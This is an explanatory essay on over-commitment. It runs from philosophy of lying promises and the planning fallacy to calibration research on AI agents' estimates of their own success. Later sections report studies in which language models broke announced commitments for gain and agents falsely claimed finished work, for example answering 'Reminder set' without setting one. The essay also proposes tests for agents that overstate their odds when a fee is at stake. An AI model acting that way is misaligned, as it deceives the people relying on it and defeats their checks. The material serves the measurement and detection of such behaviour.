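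Some delegators cannot use odds. Suppose a manager needs ten contractors to finish their parts of a project by the same day, and each tells him that she has a 90% chance of doing so. If their chances are independent, the project has only about a 35% chance of being ready on time. He may prefer to pay more for firm commitments, with each contractor responsible for finding a replacement if she falls behind.

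A plain promise can also make success more likely. Liberman mentions what the philosopher David Owens calls a "prophylactic promise", one that helps the promisor do what she promised. Someone who promises a friend that they will finish a marathon together may keep running because she doesn't want to let him down. If she had said she had a 60% chance of finishing, she might find it easier to stop. D'Cruz and Kalef agree that dwelling on the odds can weaken a person's resolve, and they allow people to avoid doing so when they are only deciding what to do, but not when they are inviting someone else to rely on them.

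They do accept an exception, which an anonymous reviewer suggested. A child is trapped in a burning building and is too frightened to jump unless you promise to catch her. "I'll try" would not persuade her, and the fire will probably trap her if she stays. They concede that you may be justified in promising outright, even against the evidence.

The acceptance rule supports this promise, because the child has little to lose by jumping and her life to gain. But the requirement to state the odds counts against it, since she would not jump if she heard them. The exception to that requirement is narrow. It applies only because the child cannot act on the odds in her own interest. A firm deciding whom to hire can, so the programmer cannot leave out the jobs she finished late just because the firm would find a plain "yes" more reassuring.

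## Sincere and insincere over-commitment

Two programmers each tell a firm that they have an 80% chance of repairing its payroll by Friday, but each actually has a 40% chance. The first believes her figure, while the second thinks her chance is about 40% and has doubled it to get the job. The firm loses the same amount whichever of them fails, but only the second programmer has deceived it. Her over-commitment is insincere because she thinks she will probably fail. The first programmer's is sincere, though she may still be to blame if she could easily have discovered her mistake.

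### When a promise is a lie

The philosopher J. L. Austin thought that promising something you don't intend to do is deceitful but is not a lie, because someone who says "I promise" really has promised and so has said nothing false. Marsili (2016), in *Lying by promising*, disagrees. He builds on Searle and Vanderveken's point that nobody can promise to do something without also committing to the claim that they will do it. The promise expresses an intention, and the claim expresses a belief. On his account, a promise is insincere if the speaker does not intend to perform, or believes that she will not, or both.

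He supports this with a test like Beddor's. "I promise that I'll pick you up at six, but I don't intend to" is absurd, and so is "I promise that I'll pick you up at six, but I don't believe I will." If sincerity depended only on intention, the second sentence should sound better than it does.

Marsili's main example is a mechanic who promises to repair a car by next week. The mechanic means to do his best but thinks the damage is so serious that he will almost certainly fail. Marušić has suggested that such a person may be irrational rather than insincere, on the ground that nobody can rationally intend to do what he believes he won't do. Marsili replies that people can rationally intend anything they aren't certain to fail at. Someone who will very probably be late for work can still intend to arrive on time.

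Marsili and Marušić disagree about how much doubt a person can have and still promise sincerely. Marsili counts a claim as insincere only if the speaker is more confident that it is false than that it is true. So a programmer can promise a working payroll without lying if she gives herself a 60% chance of delivering it, but not if she gives herself 40%. Marušić is stricter and thinks even 66% is too low. If Marsili is right, the programmer's promise can be sincere at 60% even though her chance of success is below the firm's two-in-three threshold.

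### Asking ordinary speakers

Marsili tested his definition on 166 American residents recruited online. Each read one short story about a man called Coco and said whether Coco had lied. In one story, Coco promises his spouse, Baba, that he won't drink alcohol at a party. In the other, he is a mechanic who promises to repair Baba's car by next week. Each story had a version in which Coco lacked both the intention and the belief, and a version in which he lacked only one of them. In a later experiment, 55 new participants read only the versions in which Coco lacked one of the two. They also had the option of calling his words deceptive, in case the earlier participants had chosen "lie" for want of a better word.

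| Story | Coco's state of mind | Called it a lie | Called it a lie when "deceptive" was also available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Intends to drink and expects to | 38 of 40 | Not tested |
| Party | Intends to drink but expects to find no alcohol | 40 of 44 | 24 of 26 |
| Repair | Doesn't intend to repair the car and expects not to | 39 of 41 | Not tested |
| Repair | Intends to repair the car but expects to fail | 30 of 41 | 26 of 29 |

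A further experiment with 104 people used a seven-point scale, and at least 84% of those who read either mixed version chose a point on the "lie" side. (The paper prints the labels of this scale the wrong way round for its results.)

The answers support Marsili's claim that either a missing intention or a missing belief is enough to make a promise a lie. They are weaker evidence about which is worse. People called the bluffing mechanic a liar less often in the first experiment, and Marsili suggests that they blamed him less because he meant to do what he could. But each mixed state of mind appeared in only one story, so the difference may come from the stories. The difference also disappeared when people could choose "deceptive" as well. Because the mechanic was "almost certain" that he would fail, the experiments don't show whether people would call him a liar if he thought he had a 40%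 chance of succeeding.

In the party story, Coco will probably keep his promise, because he expects the hosts to have no alcohol, yet nearly everyone called the promise a lie. Delegates can lie in the same way. Suppose a programmer promises to repair the payroll software but plans to do nothing, because she expects the supplier to fix it on Thursday. She has lied to the firm even if its staff are paid on time.

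### Six states of mind behind a failed "yes"

Marsili's definition separates lying promises from other promises, but people who make the other kind come to believe they will succeed in quite different ways. The translator who agrees to translate an Old Norse saga but knows too little Old Norse might be in any of six states of mind.

| Case | Does she intend to translate it? | Does she think she can? | How carefully did she judge? | What is wrong | What she owes the publisher, besides any agreed remedy |
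|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying promise | No | Perhaps | It makes no difference | She lies about her intention | The truth at once, and compensation for the deception |
| Bluff | Yes, she will try | No | Well enough to know better | She hides odds that she knows | Her real odds, before the publisher turns others away |
| Indifference | Yes, she will try | She has no view | She never asked herself | She offers a guess as an assurance | An admission that she doesn't know, and a test of her Norse |
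| Wishful self-deception | Yes | Yes | She explained away signs that she couldn't | She protects her belief from the evidence | An outside judgement of her work |
| Carelessness | Yes | Yes | She skipped an easy check | She exposes the publisher to an avoidable risk | The check she skipped, and help with any loss it would have prevented |
| Reasonable error | Yes | Yes | She took reasonable care | Nothing, although the promise fails | Prompt notice |

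The bluff is the easiest of the dishonest cases to correct. If the translator tells the publisher that she will try but expects to fail, she is no longer deceiving anyone, and the publisher may even hire her if nobody else reads Norse. A translator who doesn't intend to do the work can't correct her promise by stating her odds of success, so she has to change her mind or withdraw.

Indifference is harder to classify. Imagine that the translator needs the fee, has never tried to read a saga, and avoids thinking about whether she could. She doesn't believe that she will fail, so on Marsili's definition she isn't lying. But she doesn't believe that she will succeed either, so her "yes" is not fully sincere. On an older account, a speaker is insincere whenever she lacks the attitude that her words express, so the indifferent translator would be insincere. Marsili rejects this account because,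 on it, someone who asserts what she thinks is only probably true would also be insincere. One could accept his point about probable beliefs and still say that a person with no belief at all should not talk as if she had one.

The self-deceived translator believes she can do the job, or thinks she believes it. Marsili holds that people lie only if they are aware of the mismatch between what they express and what they think, so the translator isn't lying. Her fault is how she treated the evidence. Perhaps an editor once corrected every line of her Norse, and she decided that the editor was pedantic. Asking her to think again would help the publisher little, because she would use the same judgement that misled her before. The publisher should ask somebody else to read a sample chapter.

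A careless translator would have learned that she couldn't translate the saga if she had spent an hour on its first page. How much checking she owed depends on how much effort it would have taken and how much the publisher stood to lose. The translator whom an examiner passed by mistake had taken a reasonable precaution by having her ability tested.

A sincere over-commitment can also become insincere. Suppose the examined translator discovers in the second week that she can't follow the text. She made her promise sincerely, but if she now says nothing until the deadline, she is deceiving the publisher, which still relies on a claim she no longer believes.

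### Promissory fraud

Insincere promising can be a legal wrong as well as a moral one. In American law, a person commits promissory fraud by making a promise that she does not intend to keep. In *Insincere Promises* (2005), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Gregory Klass explain that a promise can be a lie because the promisor tells the other party that she intends to perform. If she has no such intention, she has misrepresented a fact about her own mind. A finding of fraud matters in practice because it may allow a court to award punitive damages, which are seldom available for an ordinary breach of contract.

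Failing to perform does not prove fraud, since honest people fail too. The publisher would need evidence of what the translator intended when she signed. For example, she might have sold the same three weeks to another client, or written to a friend that she would take the advance and do nothing.

A rule about intention applies less well to the bluff, because the bluffing translator does intend to try. The publisher would have a better argument if the translator had claimed to read Norse fluently, since that is a false statement about her present skill. If she only said "yes", the publisher may have to rely on ordinary contract law, under which her honesty makes little difference to what she owes.

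### Students who believed their own forecasts

Many people who over-commit seem to believe what they say. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their final-year theses. Those who finished within the study period took an average of 55.5 days, compared with the 33.9 they had predicted. Fewer than a third of the students met their best estimate, and only about half finished by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible.

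People commit the planning fallacy, a term Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced, when they are confident that their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects have run late. *Backward planning*, a later paper, reports that researchers have since found that people underestimate completion times in many kinds of personal, academic and paid work.

The students might have named early dates to impress the researchers. Buehler and colleagues tested this with 104 other students, who predicted when they would finish one academic task and one non-academic task, such as mending a bicycle. The researchers told half of them that they would compare the predictions with the results. Students who were only trying to look good would have had a reason to be more cautious in that group, but both groups were equally optimistic. The students also said they were 74% sure,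 on average, of meeting their academic predictions, but they met only 37% of them.

The researchers asked 78 students to think aloud while making their predictions. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts concerned plans for getting the work done, 7% past experience, and 3% possible problems. The students could remember finishing work late, but they tended to attribute it to temporary causes specific to the occasion, while they explained their friends' lateness by more lasting causes. A programmer who blames each of her four late jobs on a different piece of bad luck will likewise learn little from them.

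In another experiment, 123 students predicted when they would finish a computer exercise that took about an hour. Some first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work, which alone made little difference. Others also described how they might finish the new exercise at their usual time. On average, this second group predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, while students given no prompt predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. In the second group, 60% finished by the time they had predicted, compared with 29% of those given no prompt.

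The exercise removed the optimism but did not make individual predictions more accurate. They were still off by about two days on average, too late as often as too early. A delegate who uses this method may stop overpromising in general but still be unable to tell which of her jobs will run late. Outside observers in the last of these studies paid more attention to people's records, but they overestimated how long the work would take.

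The students were only predicting when they would finish, and nobody had hired them to do the work. In the study of 104 students, 81% of those with a deadline for their academic task met it, although only 39% finished by the time they had predicted. Likewise, a programmer who has promised a payroll by Friday may be more likely to finish on time than one who has only guessed that she will be done by then.

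The students' mistakes are still not entirely innocent. In a classroom survey, students reported that they had finished about two thirds of their earlier projects later than they expected. Someone who knows her projects usually run late and still gives a delegator her first guess has skipped an easy check. "I honestly thought I'd finish" is a weaker excuse for a professional who has read about the planning fallacy.

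### Underestimates that win approval

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large building projects, attributes many cost overruns to dishonesty. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared estimated and actual costs for 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects, and the average overrun was 28%. The average was highest for railways, at about 45%, and lowest for roads, at about 20%.

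The researchers argue that if forecasters were making honest mistakes, about as many estimates would be too high as too low. Forecasters would also learn from their mistakes, yet estimates had not improved in 70 years. A low estimate helps a project win approval, and the people who gave it seldom suffer when the project goes over budget. The researchers conclude that lying best explains the figures, though they say they have not conclusively proved it.

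Martin Wachs, a scholar of transport planning, gathered more direct evidence in interviews that Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe. Planners, engineers and economists told him they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's cost estimates and raised its passenger forecasts for a local politician who wanted it built. But Wachs interviewed people from only a few projects, so their admissions don't show how common the practice is.

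The argument from learning is less convincing than it looks. Students who know they usually finish late still predict that they will finish early, and Kahneman and his colleague Dan Lovallo objected in 2003 that experts can fail to learn too. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) reports that forecasters do not name optimism as a main cause of their errors, but notes that they may be unaware of it.

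Selection could also produce overruns without any dishonesty. Suppose two railways would each cost 100, and honest forecasters estimate one at 90 and the other at 110. If the city builds the one that looks cheaper, that railway will overrun its estimate by 11%. The firm that hired the most confident of five equally good agents made the same mistake. Somebody chose to build each of the 258 projects, so selection may explain some of their average overrun, though the figures don't show how much.

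Flyvbjerg later changed his emphasis. In *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021), he recalls discussing the question with Kahneman and agreeing that optimism and deliberate misstatement both contribute. He expects optimism to dominate in small projects that attract little attention from senior managers, and misstatement in large ones under strong political pressure. A consultant told him of an engineer who knowingly gave estimates below the expected cost, explaining that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

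### Telling optimism from misstatement

An optimist and a liar may give a delegator the same figure, so the figure alone can't distinguish them. It helps to have a second estimate, from a setting in which the delegate gains nothing by exaggerating. The programmer might have written one in her own notes or given one to a friend. Her overconfidence then divides into two parts:

stated chance − actual success rate = (stated chance − private estimate) + (private estimate − actual success rate)

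Suppose that over many jobs a programmer tells her clients she has an 80% chance of success on average, privately estimates 60%, and succeeds half the time. She overstates her chance to clients by 30 points, of which 20 come from misstating her own estimate and 10 from honest error in that estimate.

Varying the reward gives further evidence, if one looks at both estimates.

| When accepting pays more | Likely explanation |
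|---|---|
| The stated chance rises and the private estimate stays the same | Deliberate misstatement |
| Both rise | Wishful thinking |
| Neither rises, but both are too high | Ordinary overconfidence |

A rise in the stated chance of success does not by itself show dishonesty, because people can also convince themselves of things they benefit from believing. Flyvbjerg cites experiments in which a sense of power made people more optimistic about risks. When powerful people make decisions about large projects, the pressure that encourages lying may therefore also encourage honest optimism.

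A delegate's choices can be better evidence of her confidence than the estimate she gives. With the earlier fee of £3,000 and penalty of £5,000, she can expect to profit only if her chance of success is above 62.5%. If she says 80% but refuses these terms, the firm has some reason to doubt that she believes it. But she may have refused because she cannot afford to lose £5,000, so the test works better with small sums.

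The method that removed the students' optimism can also help distinguish sincere from insincere over-commitment. A sincere but careless programmer should give a less optimistic estimate once she has to connect it with her four late jobs. An engineer who already knows the true cost learns nothing from the exercise, and will revise his figure only if he thinks someone might catch him.

### Applying the tests to an AI agent

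Researchers can apply these tests more thoroughly to an AI agent than to a person. They can offer the coding agent the same payroll job a thousand times, each time with no memory of the other offers, and change only the reward for accepting. A human programmer would remember the earlier offers and might guess what the researchers were looking for.

What counts as the agent's private estimate is less clear. One could ask a separate copy of the agent, in a conversation with no client and no fee, how likely it is to succeed, but this is only another prompt, and language models can answer differently when the wording changes. Suppose the agent says 60% to a neutral tester and 80% to the client. If rewording the question without changing its meaning also moves the answer by 20 points, the gap is no evidence of dishonesty. If rewording moves the answer by only 3 points, and the gap widens as the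 fee rises, exaggeration is a much better explanation.

A series of offers can test whether an agent's choices fit the odds it states. Suppose each offer gives the agent one point for success and deducts *k* points for failure. Under the acceptance rule, the agent's threshold is *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 50% when *k* is 1, about 67% when *k* is 2, and 80% when *k* is 4. An agent that tells the firm it has a 90% chance of success, but accepts only when *k* is 1, is choosing as if its chance were between 50% and 67%. Models' choices can fit the odds they state, but an agent that passes this test may still be wrong about its ability.

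### Models that break announced commitments

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models keep their word when they gain by breaking it. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played six standard games from game theory. In each scenario, the prompt told a model what it and the other players had publicly announced they would do, and the model then chose its real action in private. Averaged over models, games and group sizes, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios.

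In one game, each of three players has five tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among the players. If all three announce that they will contribute everything and do so, each ends with 7.5 tokens. If only one breaks the announcement and contributes nothing, that player ends with 10 and the others with 5 each. In other games, a player can break an announcement without hurting the group, as when several people have volunteered for a job that needs only one.

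On average, the models took a profitable departure 72.9% of the time when it did the group no harm and 38.4% of the time when it harmed the group. Concern for the others may explain some of this difference, but other features of the games may also explain part of it, because the harmless and harmful opportunities arose largely in different games.

The results provide little evidence of whether the models would have promised insincerely. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model faced the same choices. No model announced an intention or belief it had formed, and on Marsili's definition, whether a promise is a lie depends only on what the promisor thinks when she makes it. Someone who promises sincerely and later changes her mind has broken her word without lying. Shi and colleagues use the term more broadly, calling every departure from an announcement a lie.

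They expect that models which break assigned announcements would probably break their own too. That is possible, but a person may feel less bound by words that somebody else chose for her. The prompts also told the models to maximise their payout, and no rule made an announcement binding. A model that followed these instructions may have treated the announcement as only a move in a game. The experiment also doesn't test competence, since the models could have carried out every announced action.

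Shi and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5.1, to rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements. For most of the models studied, the majority of this reasoning showed little sign that the model was aware of going back on anything. The abstract of *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, describes this as a lack of "metacognitive awareness". The longer version uses the more cautious term "verbalized awareness". This caution is justified because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, and a model may use information that it doesn't write down, just as a person can knowingly break a promise without saying so.

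### Reporting work that isn't finished

An agent can also mislead a delegator after accepting a task, by reporting that it has finished when it has not. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, cite work by Smyth and colleagues (2026) on agents that do this. They describe a single-reply version of the problem, which they call a false action claim. A user asks for a reminder, and the agent answers "Reminder set" without having set one. (Their main subject is a related fault, the promise of later action that nothing in the agent's set-up can carry out.)

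A false report of this kind is easier to detect than a bad promise, because the facts already exist. Tang and colleagues check whether the agent used a tool that would have done what it claims. A false report can also do more damage. If the coding agent promises on Monday to repair the payroll, the firm can still check its progress on Wednesday, but if the agent says on Thursday that the repair is finished, the firm may stop checking and learn otherwise only when its staff aren't paid.

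The check shows that the report was false, but not why the agent made it. The agent might have run a test that was too easy and reported success when it passed, which would resemble carelessness. Or it might have reported that everything passed when the record of its work shows three failed tests. The truth was then available to the agent, but it may have overlooked it, as a careless programmer may overlook an error message on her screen. To help tell whether the agent used the information and misreported it, researchers could vary whether the firm will be able to check the work. If false reports become more common when the firm can't check, while the agent still describes its failures accurately to a neutral tester, misstatement becomes the more likely explanation.

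### From behaviour to belief

Even a clear result of that kind would leave room for doubt about what the agent believes. It might plan around an estimate of its chances, say 60%, but tell the firm 90%. Or it might have no settled estimate and produce a number to suit each conversation. Its answers might be the same in both cases. Marsili's definition applies readily if the agent has a settled estimate, because then it has a belief that its words contradict. If it has none, it is closer to the indifferent translator, who gives an assurance without having a view.

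Probes, which read information from a model's internal activity, might help to separate these possibilities. Shi and colleagues suggest combining them with behavioural tests. If a probe found the same 60% estimate whether the agent was talking to a tester or to the firm, and if altering that estimate changed how the agent planned its work, there would be better reason to call it a belief. A probe that only predicted failure would be weaker evidence, since a system can contain information that doesn't guide what it does.

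The firm can protect itself without knowing whether the agent is sincere. If the agent overstates its chances of success by 30 points whenever a fee is at stake, the firm can subtract 30 points. But whoever trains the agent needs to know the cause. Showing the agent more of its past failures may correct an honest mistake, but will do little good if it already takes those failures into account and leaves them out of what it tells the client.

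## How an AI agent's knowledge of its own ability is measured

A firm can correct its coding agent's estimates of success, for example by subtracting 30 percentage points, only if somebody has measured how far off those estimates usually are. Researchers measure this by asking an agent how likely it is to complete a task, having it attempt the task separately, and comparing its estimates with its results over many tasks.

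### Asking, attempting and comparing

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, applied this design to 1,140 short Python tasks. They showed a language model each task, told it not to solve the task yet, and asked for the percentage chance that it would succeed in a single attempt. In a separate conversation, they had the model write the code and checked whether the code worked. Because the conversations were separate, the model could not base its estimate on code it had already written.

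Earlier research studied a similar question about factual knowledge. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) defines P(IK), the "probability that I know", as the probability a model gives, before proposing any answer, that it will answer a question correctly. P(True) is the probability the model gives that an answer it has already proposed is correct.

In one study, researchers estimated a model's chance of answering a question correctly by having it answer 30 times, with some randomness in its choice of words. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, they put its chance at about two thirds. They then trained the model to predict these chances from the questions alone.

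A high success rate does not always show knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues give an example they credit to the researcher Owain Evans, in which a model is asked to name a composite number (one that is not prime) between 1 and 100. A model that picks at random will be right about three times in four, so, like Mele's die-thrower, it can succeed without any skill.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extended the measure from questions to whole tasks. It defines P(IS), the "probability that I succeed", as the probability that an agent built on a given model will complete a task, given the information available when the researchers ask. A coding agent may need dozens of file edits, commands and test runs to complete a task, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result.

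The "I" in P(IS) is imprecise, because the agent that gives the estimate and the agent that does the work run on the same model but may have different instructions and see different information. Giving the estimate is therefore somewhat like predicting whether someone else with the same training will succeed.

### Before, during and after the work

An agent's estimate of its own ability depends on the information it has when asked, and asking at different times helps the delegator make different decisions.

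| When researchers ask | What the agent can see | What the delegator can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | The task and the existing code | Whether to give the agent the job |
| During the work | The work done so far as well | Whether to let the agent continue |
| After the work | The finished repair | Whether to check the repair before using it |

To decide whether to turn the other contractor away on Monday, the firm needs an estimate given before the work starts (in-advance confidence). Kaddour and colleagues obtained such estimates by letting an agent read the code but blocking it from running or changing anything.

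To see how estimates change during the work, researchers asked agents again after 25%, 50% and 75% of their steps. In a set of longer tasks, Barkan and colleagues asked after every action, up to 70 actions. Some agents finished much sooner, so the researchers carried each agent's last estimate forward. Otherwise, the estimates at step 50 would have come only from the slowest and probably hardest tasks.

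An agent that has seen the finished repair has more information, but a faulty repair can look convincing. In one example from Kaddour and colleagues, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the work and 82% after seeing a repair that turned out to fail. They also told the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate, which changes what it looks for without giving it new evidence.

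An agent may judge its own ability well at one stage of a task and badly at another. For example, an agent that reliably notices its own mistakes once it has started work may still accept too many jobs.

### Scoring five estimates by hand

Suppose the coding agent gives estimates for five repairs and then attempts them.

| Repair | Stated chance of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Success |
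| B | 0.8 | Failure |
| C | 0.7 | Success |
| D | 0.6 | Failure |
| E | 0.5 | Failure |

**Overconfidence** is the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate. The estimates average 0.70 and the agent succeeded in two repairs out of five, or 0.40, so its overconfidence is 0.30. Large errors in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, an agent has an overconfidence of zero if it is certain it will complete one job and fail another, and the opposite happens in both cases.

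**Expected calibration error** prevents some of this cancelling. Researchers sort the estimates into groups, find the gap between the average estimate and the success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups of equal size, but two are enough for five repairs. A and B have an average estimate of 0.85 and a success rate of 0.50, a gap of 0.35. C, D and E have an average estimate of 0.60 and a success rate of one third, a gap of about 0.27. The weighted average gap is 0.30.

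The calibration error equals the overconfidence because the estimates are too high in both groups. It also depends on how the estimates are grouped. If each repair were its own group, the calibration error would be 0.46, so figures from studies that group estimates differently are not strictly comparable.

**The Brier score** needs no groups. It counts a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and averages the squared differences between the estimates and the results:

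(0.1² + 0.8² + 0.3² + 0.6² + 0.5²) / 5 = 1.35 / 5 = 0.27

Lower scores are better. An agent with no knowledge of its ability could score 0.25 by answering 0.5 every time, which is slightly better than this agent did. Even an agent that knew its exact chances would rarely score zero. If it succeeds in 60% of attempts at a task and always says 0.6, it will score 0.24 on average.

**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, which is how well the estimates separate successes from failures. One way to calculate it is to pair every success with every failure and find the fraction of pairs in which the success had the higher estimate, counting ties as half. Two successes and three failures make six pairs. Repair A has a higher estimate than all three failures, and C has a higher estimate than D and E but not B. The success has the higher estimate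 in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

### What a delegator can correct

A firm that knows the agent is overconfident by 0.3 can subtract 0.3 from every estimate. This lowers the Brier score from 0.27 to 0.18 but leaves the AUROC at 5/6, because the order of the estimates doesn't change.

Suppose a second agent attempts the same repairs with the same results but reports a confidence of 0.7 every time. Its overconfidence is also 0.30, and the firm can correct it the same way.

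| Estimates | Overconfidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, as stated | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| First agent, minus 0.3 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Second agent, as stated | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Second agent, minus 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The second agent's estimates are identical, so they form a single group. After correction, the second agent is perfectly calibrated, yet its estimates are less useful. The firm can use them to predict that two in five repairs will succeed, but not to identify which repairs those will be.

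The difference affects which jobs the firm should hand over. Suppose it gains 100 from each success and loses 100 from each failure, so a job is worth handing over only if its chance of success is above 0.5. If the firm uses the first agent's uncorrected estimates, it hands over repairs A to D and gains nothing overall, because two succeed and two fail. With the corrected estimates, it hands over only A and gains 100. The second agent's corrected estimate is always 0.4, so the firm gives it no work and misses both successes. Adjusting identical estimates can't separate the jobs the agent would complete from those it would fail. The firm would need other information, such as the agent's record on each kind of repair.

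Researchers usually correct estimates with a curve instead of subtracting a fixed amount. In Platt scaling, they fit an S-shaped curve that converts stated chances into observed success rates. An upward-sloping curve preserves the order of the estimates, so it cannot improve AUROC. Kaddour and colleagues used this method to examine their instruction to look for bugs. If the instruction had improved an agent's judgement, it should have lowered estimates more for failures than for successes. For one of their three models, it lowered both by almost the same amount.

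A correction learned from one kind of work may not suit another, as the auctions between language models suggested. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict its success on trivia questions and tested it on arithmetic. Its AUROC was higher on arithmetic than on trivia (0.93 against 0.86), but its Brier score was worse (0.19 against 0.15). Its predictions separated well the sums it would get right from those it would get wrong, but the probabilities were badly off. Training it on arithmetic and other tasks as well lowered its Brier score on arithmetic to 0.04.

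### What can distort the results

Some language models write out hidden reasoning before they reply. If researchers ask such a model whether it could write a short function, it may write the function in its reasoning and then report how confident it is in that code. The researchers would then be measuring how well the model checks finished work, when they wanted to measure how well it predicts its success.

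For short tasks, Barkan and colleagues prevented this by switching off the hidden working, although that meant testing some models differently from how a delegator might use them. For longer tasks, which a model could not complete in its hidden working alone, they left it on for some models.

An agent may also state one probability and act on another. Barkan and colleagues tested for this by offering models contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. They checked whether each model accepted contracts when its stated chance of success was above some cut-off and declined the rest, allowing the cut-off to change with the model's winnings so far. The great majority of decisions fitted such a rule, which suggests that the stated chances guided the choices.

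But each model gave its estimate and then its decision in the same reply, so it may have chosen the decision to match the number it had just written. Asking for the decisions in a separate conversation that never mentioned probabilities would be a stricter test.

The acceptance rule sets the threshold for these contracts at 50%, but a model might accept only when it states a chance of success above 70%. Such a high cut-off has two possible explanations. The model may believe its stated figure but dislike losses, giving a lost dollar about 2.3 times the weight of a gained one. Or it may act as if its stated 70% were really 50%. Barkan and colleagues interpret high cut-offs as risk aversion, but the decisions alone fit either explanation.

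Faulty tests can make an agent look worse than it is. Suppose repair B was correct but the test rejected it. The agent actually succeeded three times out of five, so its overconfidence was 0.10 instead of 0.30, its Brier score was 0.15 instead of 0.27, and its AUROC was a perfect 1 instead of 0.83. A test that is too lenient counts bad repairs as successes. Researchers can check for both problems by having people review a sample of the work, starting with failures the agent was confident about.

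The wording of the question matters too. Barkan and colleagues warned the models in the first experiment that a later failure would have very serious consequences, and told those attempting the longer tasks that they would be judged on the accuracy of their estimates. A client who asks "Can you fix this by Friday?" gives no such warning, so an agent may answer less carefully than it would in an experiment.

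Small samples also leave a lot of uncertainty. Kaddour and colleagues gave each model 100 tasks, and one model completed only 22. Another model had an AUROC of 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.75, so it may have done no better than chance.

### Self-knowledge or a judgement of difficulty?

Suppose a coding agent gives itself a 95% chance of correcting a spelling mistake on a web page and a 10% chance of rewriting a bank's database in an hour. Both estimates may be accurate, but any programmer could have made them. They show that the agent can tell easy tasks from hard ones, which it could do without knowing anything about itself.

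The contract experiment cannot separate a model's ability to predict its own success from its ability to predict other models' success. Barkan and colleagues built the experiment from tasks that all the tested models had solved and tasks that all of them had failed, with small changes for two models released later. On such tasks, each model's result is the same as the other models' results.

A better test uses tasks that some models can do and others can't. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size and design that had learned from different data. On trivia questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average P(IK), its estimate of the probability that it knew the answer, was 0.46. On questions that only model B answered correctly, it was 0.41. B averaged 0.48 on the questions only it answered correctly and 0.41 on those only A did. If the models had judged only difficulty,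 neither should have given higher estimates to the questions it knew. They therefore seem to have had some self-knowledge, but the differences, five points for A and seven for B, are small.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can predict it. They asked models about replies they had not yet given, such as what the second character of their reply would be if they had to complete a certain sentence. Before training, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then trained one model on examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same kind and number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

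After training, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, with 49.4% accuracy compared with Llama's 36.6%. More examples did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the models they tested have privileged access to themselves, meaning information that an outside observer lacks. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that one model may predict itself better than another does only because the two models differ. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research that supports this objection. In that research, models were generally better at predicting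 models similar to themselves, and they predicted themselves no better than one would expect given that a model is most similar to itself. Similarly, a programmer's twin might predict her work well without any access to her thoughts.

Even if the models do have privileged access, it may not help much with delegated tasks. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its reply by internally working out what it would say. This is feasible for a single word, but the models did no better than simple guessing when they had to predict features of longer replies, such as the main character's name in a story. A payroll repair is much longer than a story. Predicting success is also harder because whether a reply is correct depends on the world, so a model can't read this off from the reply it has worked out, as it can the second character.

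In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) tested how well 15 models could predict their own responses without being trained to do so. In one test, each model named five words it associated with a target word, and in a separate conversation predicted which words from a list it had named. The best model was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another test, the models predicted whether they would answer each of about 1,000 requests, some of them harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models tested, was right only 32% of the time.

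In the test closest to delegation, each model sorted four exam questions from easiest to hardest for itself. Ezra and colleagues counted questions the model got wrong as harder than those it got right, and ranked questions within each group by the length of its answers. The larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order, and the smaller ones about 60%. Models that reason before replying answered more questions correctly than similar models that don't (88% against 80%), but were no better at ranking them.

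Ezra and colleagues counted replies in the wrong format as errors, so a low score may partly reflect a failure to follow instructions. They also did not ask any model to rank the questions for another model, so the larger models may have reached 70% just by judging which questions were hard in general.

Another experiment gives clearer evidence of poor self-knowledge. The researchers asked each model to write a question it would probably get wrong. One small Llama model wrote a question about the capital of France and explained that it might answer Berlin, but it answered correctly when asked. Nearly all the models wrote factual questions they could answer.

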